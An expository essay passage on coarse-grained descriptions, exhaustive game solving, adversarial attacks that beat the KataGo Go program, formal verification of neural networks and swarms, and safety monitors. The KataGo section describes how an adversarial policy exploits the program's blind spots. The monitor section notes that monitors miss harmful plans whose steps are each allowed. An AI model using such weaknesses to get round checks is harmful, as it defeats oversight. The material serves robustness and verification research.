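Rosas and colleagues look for such levels by grouping together histories that lead to the same predictions. They do this once with large-scale histories and once with microscopic ones, predicting only large-scale behaviour each time. If the microscopic histories allow better predictions, some microscopic detail still matters and the higher level is not self-sufficient. The blocks of rule 146 pass this test because the colours of three neighbouring blocks determine the middle block's next colour, whatever patterns the white blocks contain.

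Rosas and colleagues applied their framework to several models, including models of magnets, diffusion and memory in the brain. They note that the right level can be hard to find. In deep learning, for example, even a complete description of a network's parts may not reveal where emergent behaviour occurs. They also warn that a description based on observations may fail when someone intervenes in the system. It is certain to hold only if the observations cover the whole system or the intervention leaves the observed probabilities unchanged, and an attacker is likely to look for an intervention that changes them.

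### From prediction to guarantee

Rule 146 gives an example of a higher-level guarantee. If a row starts without three adjacent black cells, it will never contain them, because they can come only from five adjacent black cells in the previous step. This holds for a row of any length, even though the detailed pattern looks random. The guarantee is possible because the coarse description retains the property in question. The same description would not help predict the colour of a particular cell after 10,000 steps.

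A description that is only right on average cannot support a guarantee of this kind. In Life, researchers can accurately measure how often a glider soon appears by running many random grids, but someone who chooses the starting pattern can ensure that one does or doesn't appear. Average behaviour may be enough to go on if faults are random and independent, but against an attacker, the coarse description has to hold for every state the attacker can cause. OpenAI's experiments, for example, did not establish that the activity pattern linked to misalignment determines a model's behaviour in every case.

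The description also has to cover faults that occur during the run. If a fault turns the white cell in 101 black, rule 146 has three adjacent black cells, which the guarantee had ruled out. If no more faults occur, any such stretch loses two cells per step and soon disappears, so the row corrects itself. If faults continue, we need a new proof that bounds how much damage can accumulate, like Toom's proof for his rule.

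For learned systems, the main obstacle is finding and checking the description. Pajouheshgar and colleagues turned their trained memories into rule tables with 512 entries, so in principle the method of Israeli and Goldenfeld applies to them. But their grids are two-dimensional, so blocks of two by two cells would require checking every arrangement of 36 cells, about 69 billion in total. Blocks of three by three would require checking about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Each cell of the lizard automaton holds 16 continuous values, so nobody could list all the arrangements, and a proof would have to cover whole ranges of values at once.

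## Exhaustive search compared with learned players in board games

A computer that checks a billion arrangements per second could check all 69 billion arrangements of 36 two-state cells in a little over a minute. A 10-by-10 grid of such cells has 2^100 arrangements, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Checking them all at the same speed would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

An exhaustive search can succeed even with a very large number of cases if it proves that most of them cannot affect the answer. Board games are good for studying this because their rules are exact and researchers have tried both exhaustive search and learning on them.

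### Minimax and pruning

In games such as chess, checkers and Othello, both players can see the whole board and nothing depends on chance. The rules alone therefore determine the result if neither player makes a mistake. The minimax method finds this result by working backwards from the end. A finished game has the value 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The value of any other position p, for the player whose turn it is, is

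V(p) = the largest value of −V(q) among all positions q that are one move away.

The minus sign is there because whatever is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

Suppose the first player has three possible moves, and the opponent's reply then ends the game. The table gives the results for the first player. The search goes through it row by row, from left to right.

| Move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
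|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Draw | Win | Draw | Draw |
| B | Loss | Skipped | Skipped | Loss |
| C | Win | Draw | Skipped | Draw at best |

Move A is worth a draw, because the opponent will avoid the reply that loses. The first player loses after the first reply to B, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies lead to. The second reply to C gives a draw, so C cannot be better than A. The game is therefore a draw.

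This shortcut is called alpha–beta pruning. The search is still a proof, because giving the opponent another possible reply can never improve the first player's result. But it proves less about the rest of the game, since it does not determine whether C is a draw or a loss.

The order in which moves are searched affects how many endings must be examined. If the drawing reply to C had come first, the search would have examined five endings instead of six. If every position has b moves and every game lasts d moves, a full search examines b^d endings, while a pruned search in the best possible order examines only about b^(d/2). When b and d are both 10, this reduces 10 billion endings to a few hundred thousand.

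### Searches that stop early

Chess games are too long for a program to search every line to the end. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, usually stopped after a limited number of moves and estimated who was ahead, using features such as the pieces left on the board. Minimax then uses these estimates in place of final results. Pruning still finds the move with the best estimate, but that move may lose if the estimates are wrong. The search proves anything about the final result only where it reaches the end of the game, as when it finds a forced checkmate.

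People have sometimes mistaken strong play for a solution. In the early 1960s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a self-proclaimed master, and according to Schaeffer and Lake (1996) in *Solving the Game of Checkers*, the win was remembered as solving the game. They distinguish this reputation from "practically" solving checkers, which their program Chinook had done by becoming the world's best player, and from provably solving it.

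### Checkers

A game is weakly solved if somebody has proved its result with perfect play and found a strategy that achieves it from the starting position. It is strongly solved if the result of every position that can arise is known. For some games, researchers know only the result. The first player can always win at Hex, for example, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, announced a weak solution of checkers after 18 years of work. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions and is a draw. They worked from both ends:

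1. **Backwards from the end:** A program determined the result of every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on up to ten. This produced a database of 39 trillion positions.
2. **Forwards from the start:** Other programs searched from the opening until they reached positions in the database. This took roughly 10¹⁴ positions.

Together, these are fewer than one in three million of all positions. Chinook's estimates guided the forward search. The researchers first treated high scores as wins and low scores as losses, and completed the proof on that assumption. They then raised the threshold and repeated the process until the proof no longer relied on estimates. A wrong estimate could therefore waste time without making the finished proof wrong.

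The resulting strategy never loses, even against an opponent who knows it in full. However, if the opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof does not always show how to win.

Schaeffer and colleagues put the proof online. To save space, they stored only the top 10 million positions, and a program recalculates the rest of a line on request in about two minutes. They ran consistency checks, compared the main lines with human analysis, and had some of the computations independently verified. They also had to fix a subtle problem with draws by repetition. A position's result may depend on which positions have already occurred, so a program can be wrong if it reuses a result stored when the same position was reached by different moves.

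They argue that even an undetected error would probably not matter, because a wrong result 40 moves into the game is very unlikely to change the result at the start. This argument is convincing for isolated errors, such as a corrupted file, but less so for a programming mistake that affects many positions in the same way.

### Othello

Othello has about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claims a weak solution, again a draw. His method was to guess first and then prove the guesses:

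1. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images and rotations as the same, and had the Othello program Edax estimate the result of each.
2. From these he selected 2,587 positions that would prove the game a draw if his predictions for all of them were correct.
3. To test the predictions, he searched ahead to positions with 36 empty squares, where Edax can calculate the exact result.
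4. Where a prediction was wrong, he selected further positions and continued until the proof was complete.

Edax solved about 1.5 billion Othello positions with 36 empty squares. In total it examined about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, or roughly one in every seven billion positions in the game.

In November 2023 the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2023) cautioned that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified the work. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, partially checked it. After another member of the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023) questioned whether Takizawa's changes to the program could make it overlook moves, Delorme inspected the changed code and approved it. He was also "pretty sure" that Edax solves endgames correctly, because he had tested it on thousands of positions.

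Takizawa considers the result nearly indisputable because most of the computers had error-correcting memory. That protects against hardware faults but not against mistakes in the programs. Delorme's approval covers the changes to Edax, but not the selection of positions or the computation itself. Takizawa has published his code and data, but no one appears to have published an independent replication. The claim is plausible, and expert players had long expected a draw, but outsiders have checked it less than the checkers proof.

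Like the checkers strategy, Takizawa's guarantees at least a draw but may miss a chance to win. In *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024), he proposes a stronger standard, which requires the correct result for every position that can arise if at least one player plays perfectly. He met this standard for Othello on a 6-by-6 board. When he tried to list all the positions on that board, he ran out of storage after more than four trillion. He also distinguishes the data a program needs to play perfectly from a proof certificate, which adds enough information for a third party to verify the solution.

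### Chess endgames

The number of chess positions is somewhere between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, and nobody has solved the game. But programmers have strongly solved every ending with up to seven pieces, including the kings. They build tables backwards from checkmate:

1. List every legal arrangement of the pieces, once for each player to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is.
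3. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a win for the opponent.
4. Repeat the third step until nothing changes. All remaining positions are draws.

The seven-piece tables cover about 424 trillion positions. The chess site Lichess announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* that Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man had completed the first free set, which anyone can download or consult online.

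Someone who distrusts the program that built a table can check the table itself. If the table also gives the number of moves to the end of the game, a position listed as won in five moves must have a move to one listed as lost in four. A position listed as a draw must have a move to another draw and no move to a position that is lost for the opponent. These checks look only one move ahead, so another person can write a simple program to run them on every entry. The same approach works for De Man's tables, which count moves to the next capture or pawn move instead of to checkmate.

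The main obstacle to larger tables is size. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the seven-piece set takes up more than 18 terabytes even in de Man's compact format, and each additional piece has multiplied the storage by more than 100. In February 2026 Lichess released 63 tebibytes of tables, described in *Op1*, which cover a large share of the eight-piece positions that occur in practice. De Man has since written a program that could in principle produce the complete eight-piece set on ordinary hardware, but in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* he says he does not expect this before the end of 2030.

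| Game | Positions | Positions examined | What the search established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10²⁰ | About 10¹⁴ | A draw from the start |
| Othello | About 10²⁸ | About 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | A draw from the start (not yet replicated) |
| Chess with up to seven pieces | About 4 × 10¹⁴ | All | The result of every position |

### Players that learn

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. The game has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many to search exhaustively. The strongest programs instead learn to play, mostly using the approach DeepMind introduced with AlphaZero in 2017.

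Such a program contains a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs, a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program combines the network with a partial search:

1. Starting from the current position, it follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
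2. The network evaluates this position.
3. The program updates the average value of every move along the path.
4. It repeats this many times, usually playing the move it has tried most often. Each repetition is called a visit.

The program learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selects and the winner of each game. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples.

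In a simplified version, the most promising move is the one with the highest value of

Q + P√N/(1 + n),

where Q is the move's estimated value, P is the probability that the network gives it, N is the number of visits to the position so far and n is the number that tried this move. Suppose one move has Q = 0.6 and P = 0.5, while another has an initial Q of 0.4 and a P of only 0.001. If the estimates stay the same, the search will not try the second move until it has made about 41,000 visits, even if that move wins by force.

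Alpha–beta pruning skips a move only after proving that it cannot affect the result. An AlphaZero-type search neglects a move because the network rates it poorly, so an error in the network can also misdirect the search that is supposed to correct it.

### How to beat KataGo

KataGo, an open-source Go program of this type, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the replies, but it could not access the weights. The researchers started with weak early versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger ones that searched more.

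The first attacker exploited an oddity in the computer scoring rules by leading KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

When they trained another attacker against this protected version, it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker took about 14 per cent as much computation to train as KataGo. It also beat the original, unprotected version:

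| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly helped. It is impractical as a defence, though, because 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

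The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it wins against KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, learned to exploit the same weakness by studying the attacker's games. He then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have used the same method against several other Go programs.

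### Defences that failed

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. A version from May 2023, using 32 visits per move, won all 50 games against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same version at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after more training, along with two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its assessment from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against all three.

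| Defence | KataGo's visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
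| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 per cent in the first row came from a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other attackers in the table all captured rings, which varied in size, shape or contents in ways that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea, which amateurs pick up easily.

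The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker hardly ever won when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Defending against a known attack also took little computation, whereas finding attacks took 18 times as much over the nine rounds as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that generating many different attacks with less computation might eventually produce a robust player. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, because playing only against copies of itself may leave KataGo with these gaps. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so the convolutional design is unlikely to be the cause.

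### Guarantees and scale

Even a person who knew the full checkers strategy could never beat it, provided the proof is correct. No Go program has a comparable guarantee. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. KataGo's excellent record in ordinary games had shown very little about how it would play in positions an opponent could deliberately create.

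The checkers guarantee, however, applies only under the exact rules that the programs modelled. If someone added a row to the board, the proof would no longer apply, whereas a learned player could be retrained by the same method. The guarantee also depends on the program that carries out the strategy, and it took 18 years to obtain for a game far smaller than Go. Learning produced a Go player that beats professionals, which exhaustive search cannot do. Rare blunders may be acceptable in a program used for analysis or as a training partner, but they are much less acceptable in a system that attackers have a reason to target.

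The two methods also work well together. The checkers and Othello proofs both used fallible estimates to choose where to search and exact calculation to establish the results. A learned network could supply better estimates without weakening the proof, as long as an exact method checks the result.

A cellular automaton also has exact rules, so researchers could treat an attack on one as a game in which the attacker changes some cells and the update rule determines the response. A 10-by-10 grid of two-state cells has more states than Othello has positions. Any guarantee about larger grids requires a proof that covers whole families of states at once, as Toom's does by enclosing errors of any shape in a triangle.

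## Proving properties of trained networks and of collectives

Toom's rule is simple enough for a person to reason about, but a trained network may have millions of weights, so a computer has to do most of the reasoning. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually by machine, that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of the property it must have.

A specification for a neural network f usually consists of a set of inputs P and a set of safe outputs Q, and requires f(x) to be in Q for every x in P. A program called a verifier tries to prove this or to find a counterexample, an input in P whose output is not in Q.

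In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the field's oldest standard example, ACAS Xu, which advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and chooses one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties it must satisfy, one of which is that it must never advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

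Nobody can write a similar rule for every picture of a cow, so researchers usually verify local robustness for image classifiers, which requires the label to stay the same for every image within distance ε of a given one. In both examples P contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover them all.

### Splitting and bounding

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which case applies to each unit, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest and smallest values are easy to find. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers can therefore solve the problem exactly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for an ACAS Xu network with 300 units.

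Verifiers avoid most of these by calculating bounds. Take a network with two units,

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

and suppose we want to prove that its output stays between 0 and 1 for every x from 0 to 2. There are four combinations of cases, but x is never negative here, so the first unit always outputs x. That leaves two.

The simplest method tracks only the interval in which each unit's output lies. The first unit outputs between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their difference is between −1 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because it includes the case where the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, which no value of x can cause.

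Splitting the range at x = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, the second unit outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is between 0 and 1. Above 1, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. This step works only if x stays a symbol until it cancels, because intervals alone would give 1 to 2 minus 0 to 1, or 0 to 2. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) uses symbols this way to tighten the bounds.

The best current verifiers can often avoid the split by bounding each undecided unit's output between two straight lines. In this example, ReLU(x − 1) is at least x − 1 and at most x/2, so f(x) is at least x − x/2 = x/2 and at most x − (x − 1) = 1.

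| Method | Proven range of f(x) |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Intervals, split at x = 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Symbols, split at x = 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Straight lines, no split | 0 to 1 |

If the linear bounds are too loose, the verifier splits a unit into its two cases, calculates tighter bounds for each, and continues only where the claim is still unresolved. Like alpha–beta pruning, this method skips cases only after proving that they cannot affect the result. As *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) explains, bounds of this kind may fail to prove a true claim but never prove a false one.

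The method can still take exponentially long. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems that are all equally hard in the worst case. Their proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up many such conditions, with a few extra units to ensure that only inputs of 0 and 1 count. Whether its output can reach the total number of conditions is then the same question as whether the puzzle has a solution. Nobody knows a fast method for all such puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Practical cases can be much easier. The best verifiers now usually need only a few seconds to settle a question about ACAS Xu.

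### What verifiers could do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest annual contest between verifiers. Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 time-limited questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the questions were about one small network that classifies sentences, and without those the share falls to 91 per cent.

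| Networks | Parameters | Questions the winner settled |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 was the largest network by far, but some of its questions allowed only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most units with only one possible case. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty to attention, which multiplies signals together and then normalises them, making good bounds harder to find. The transformers had only two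 or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The people who set the transformer questions left out those that a basic method could settle, so the winner's success rate on all images would have been higher.

Language models are much larger than the transformers in the competition. Even GPT-3, from 2020, has more than two million times as many parameters. The number of possible texts is also a problem, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that checking every text is infeasible even for modest lengths, and that verifiers need sets of texts with a structure they can exploit. Researchers can instead verify how a model behaves under small changes to the numbers that represent each word inside it, but most such changes do not correspond to another word, so the result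 may have little practical meaning.

For large language models, researchers have therefore turned to guarantees that do not cover the worst-case behaviour of the network itself. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) lists guarantees about filters placed around a model, about its behaviour on a particular distribution of prompts, and about individual actions as they happen.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools, including the winner, which gave one, gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. ACT reported that the property held in all 200 transformer questions, but these had been filtered to remove nearly all known counterexamples, so a tool that approved everything would have received the same score. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other questions. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it in two months.

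Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to supply proofs that an independent program can check. Even a correct proof may apply only to an idealised version of the network. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers may assume exact arithmetic, while the real network rounds its numbers.

### Any number of agents

These proofs mostly concern a single pass through a network. For systems that act over many steps, the standard method is model checking, in which a program checks whether a property such as "two robots never occupy the same square" holds in every state the system can reach. The number of states grows exponentially as parts are added, a problem called state explosion. Twenty robots with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states. A proof for 20 robots also does not cover 21, and the designers of a swarm may not know how many robots it will contain.

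Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London developed methods that can verify swarms of every size at once. If all robots are identical, it often does not matter which of them is in which state. Suppose each robot is red or blue, and at each step one robot may copy the colour of another. A swarm of k robots has 2^k joint states, but if we record only which colours are present, there are three possibilities: only red, only blue, or both. When only one colour is present, no robot can copy a different one, so agreement is permanent in a swarm of any size.

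Like the blocks of rule 146, the coarse description works because it keeps the information that the property depends on. We cannot use it to predict whether the larger group will win, because it leaves out the size of each group. We also cannot use it to prove that a mixed swarm will ever agree. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* uses a more elaborate finite model to represent swarms of every size, so that a program can verify properties of the rules by which they reach consensus.

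Another option is to look for a cutoff, a number of agents beyond which adding more cannot change whether the property holds. A model checker then needs to examine only systems up to that size. However, *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) states that a cutoff does not always exist.

Emergent properties often require a minimum number of parts. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), therefore look for a size above which every swarm has the property. Within their formal model, their procedure always gives the correct answer. They applied it to the Beta algorithm, a set of local rules that robots with short-range radios use to stay together. Later research used a similar approach to prove how many faults the related Alpha algorithm can withstand, whereas Pajouheshgar and colleagues estimated their error threshold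 by simulation.

The guarantees hold only if the robots are identical, follow simple rules that the designers know, and interact only in the ways the model allows. Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, show that the general verification problem is undecidable for swarms with random behaviour, and offer a procedure that settles only some cases.

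*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extended the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network and choose actions with an ordinary program. It reduced the problem of verifying any number of agents to verifying a limited number. The agents must still be built to a common design, and a verifier has to analyse the network. Verifying groups of language-model agents is much further off, because their messages can be any text and their networks are far too large to analyse.

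Engineers who want to use a swarm in the real world can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2023 Dhaminda Abeywickrama and colleagues published AERoS, a method for making such a case for the emergent behaviour of robot swarms. Its six stages run from the scope and safety requirements to verification and deployment. The example used is a swarm that stores and fetches coats at a public event. A safety case can include simulations, trials and limits on where the robots may go, so it can address dangers that are missing from the description used in model checking. But whether the evidence is sufficient is still a matter of judgement.

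### What testing can establish

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If n trials produce no failures, we can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

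After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and a significant change to the system means repeating the trials. Even with that bound, a system that people use a billion times a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day.

The bound also applies only if the system meets the same mix of situations in use as it did in the tests. For example, KataGo's record in ordinary games could not bound how often it would lose to an attacker that chose the positions.

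SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition, illustrates the difference between searching for counterexamples and proving that none exist. It samples many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs for a counterexample, and may declare the property true if it finds none, a result its developer describes as high-confidence but not sound. On 21 questions about networks that generate images, it found ten of the twelve counterexamples that the best tools found. Its answers on the other two counted as incorrect, most likely because it had declared those properties true.

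### Networks built to be checked

Certified training makes proofs easier by rewarding a network for tight bounds as well as correct answers. Ladner and colleagues report results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The certified share is the percentage of photographs that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change of the permitted size alters the label.

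| Network | Permitted change (brightness levels out of 255) | Correct | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Wide | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| Standard width | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Wide | 8 | 57.7% | 34.6% |

Networks trained without this constraint label more than 95 per cent of photographs correctly, so the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy. The wide network in the second row is slightly more accurate than the standard one but has a lower certified share. One reason may be that the verifier ran out of time on 14 per cent of its photographs, compared with 7 per cent for the standard network.

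Cellular automata can be simplified even more radically. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Pietro Miotti, Eyvind Niklasson and colleagues trained automata whose update rule is a circuit of logic gates. A gate with two inputs can compute 16 different functions, such as AND and XOR. Gradient descent needs values that can change gradually, so during training the signals range from 0 to 1. For inputs a and b, AND becomes ab and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, and each gate is a weighted mixture of all 16 functions. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest weight, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

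One of these circuits learned the rule of Conway's Game of Life, and checking all 512 patterns of a three-by-three block is enough to prove that a circuit implements that rule. Other circuits learned to produce pictures, which requires more information in each cell. With eight bits per cell, a three-by-three neighbourhood has about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, too many to list, but chip designers routinely use programs that prove facts about circuits without listing every input.

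Proving a property of the rule does not establish how the whole grid behaves. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) proves how a whole grid behaves for a pattern that people designed, a huge circuit in the Game of Life that simulates the Game of Life itself. The proof is about 9,500 lines long, and a computer checked every step. There seems to be no comparable proof for a neural cellular automaton, although a lesser-known paper may contain one. The evidence that these automata repair themselves comes from running them.

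The lizard automaton shows what such a proof would involve. One update of one cell depends on 144 numbers and uses 128 units, which is small for current verifiers. But regrowing a lizard of 500 cells over 80 steps takes more than five million unit evaluations, and any looseness in the bounds carries over from step to step and can grow. A better strategy would be to find a measure of how far the grid is from the finished picture and prove that every step reduces it. A proof about a single step would then cover any number of steps.

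### Stability certificates

Control engineers call such a measure a Lyapunov function. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. If one exists, the target is an attractor. Finding one by hand can be difficult, so Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, train a neural network to be one:

1. A learning program trains the network to meet the conditions at a sample of states.
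2. A solver searches the entire region for a state where the conditions fail.
3. If it finds one, the learning program adds that state to the sample and trains the network again.
4. If the solver proves that there is no such state, the network is a valid certificate.

In one of their examples, x changes at the rate −x + xy and y at the rate −y, and the region is a disc of radius 100. The solver rejected two candidates and accepted the third. We can also find a certificate for this system by hand. The obvious candidate, x² + y², changes at the rate −2x² + 2x²y − 2y². At x = 10 and y = 2, this is +192, so the candidate fails. Giving y more weight helps. The function

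V = x² + 2,500y²

changes at the rate −2x² + 2x²y − 5,000y², which is negative throughout the disc except at the centre. Any path that starts where V is below 10,000 therefore stays there and ends at the centre.

This kind of certificate covers unlimited time and infinitely many starting states. But the example has only two variables, and some combinations of larger networks and larger regions exceeded the time limit. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes work that extends the approach to computer programs and systems with random behaviour.

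A learned certificate gives little assurance until someone has checked it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) criticises safety arguments whose central component is an unverified network. In the 2026 competition, 80 questions concerned a learned Lyapunov function for a simulated quadrotor drone with six variables. The winner proved the required property in 68 of them and found counterexamples in the other 12.

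### Monitors

A network may not need its own proof if a simpler program can overrule it. The learned controller proposes an action, and a small, verified monitor checks whether a safe fallback will still be available afterwards. If not, the fallback takes over. For a delivery robot, the fallback could be to brake. A robot moving at speed v with braking rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), which is 2 metres at a speed of 2 metres per second and a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. If the monitor always brakes before an obstacle comes within that distance, the robot will not hit anything that stands still, whatever the network proposes.

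The guarantee assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle and that the brakes work, and the monitor causes some unnecessary stops. Monitoring also suits decentralised systems, since every robot in a swarm can carry its own monitor. For language-model agents, monitors can enforce explicit rules, such as a ban on payments without a person's approval, but they are much less useful against a harmful plan whose steps are all individually allowed.

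### The specification problem

All of these methods require someone to write down what the system must or must not do. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that if we could define correctness precisely, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore". People train a network to recognise cows because they cannot define a cow in terms of pixels. Local robustness is only a substitute for correctness, since a classifier can robustly label a cow as a horse.

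Cordeiro and colleagues add that even the set of inputs a network will encounter usually has no precise definition. Researchers approximate it with small regions around the training examples, which leaves out most of the unforeseen situations that the fourth premise is about. Formal specifications cover even less of what matters for AI agents, because nobody has a formula for honesty or for respecting a user's intentions.

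In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way around this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The specification can therefore refer to events in the world instead of pixels or weights. It also doesn't have to capture everything people value, because ruling out particular kinds of serious harm may be enough for a system with a limited job. Proponents expect AI to help write the models, specifications and proofs, which people and simpler programs could then check.

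This answer is most convincing where engineers already have good models. The 2026 competition included 69 questions about networks that plan the flow of electricity through a power grid. The specifications, which engineers can write because they know the physics of the grid, limited how far a plan could violate constraints such as the capacity of a power line. The winner settled 68 of the questions.

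Under the proposal, proving that a general-purpose assistant's answers will not cause serious harm would require a model of how people will react to them and what they will do next. Nobody has such a model, and an error in it would invalidate the guarantee even if every step of the proof were correct. Proponents can reply that developers should then restrict powerful systems to tasks for which good models exist, but that would give up much of the generality that makes these systems useful, including the ability to deal with situations nobody anticipated.
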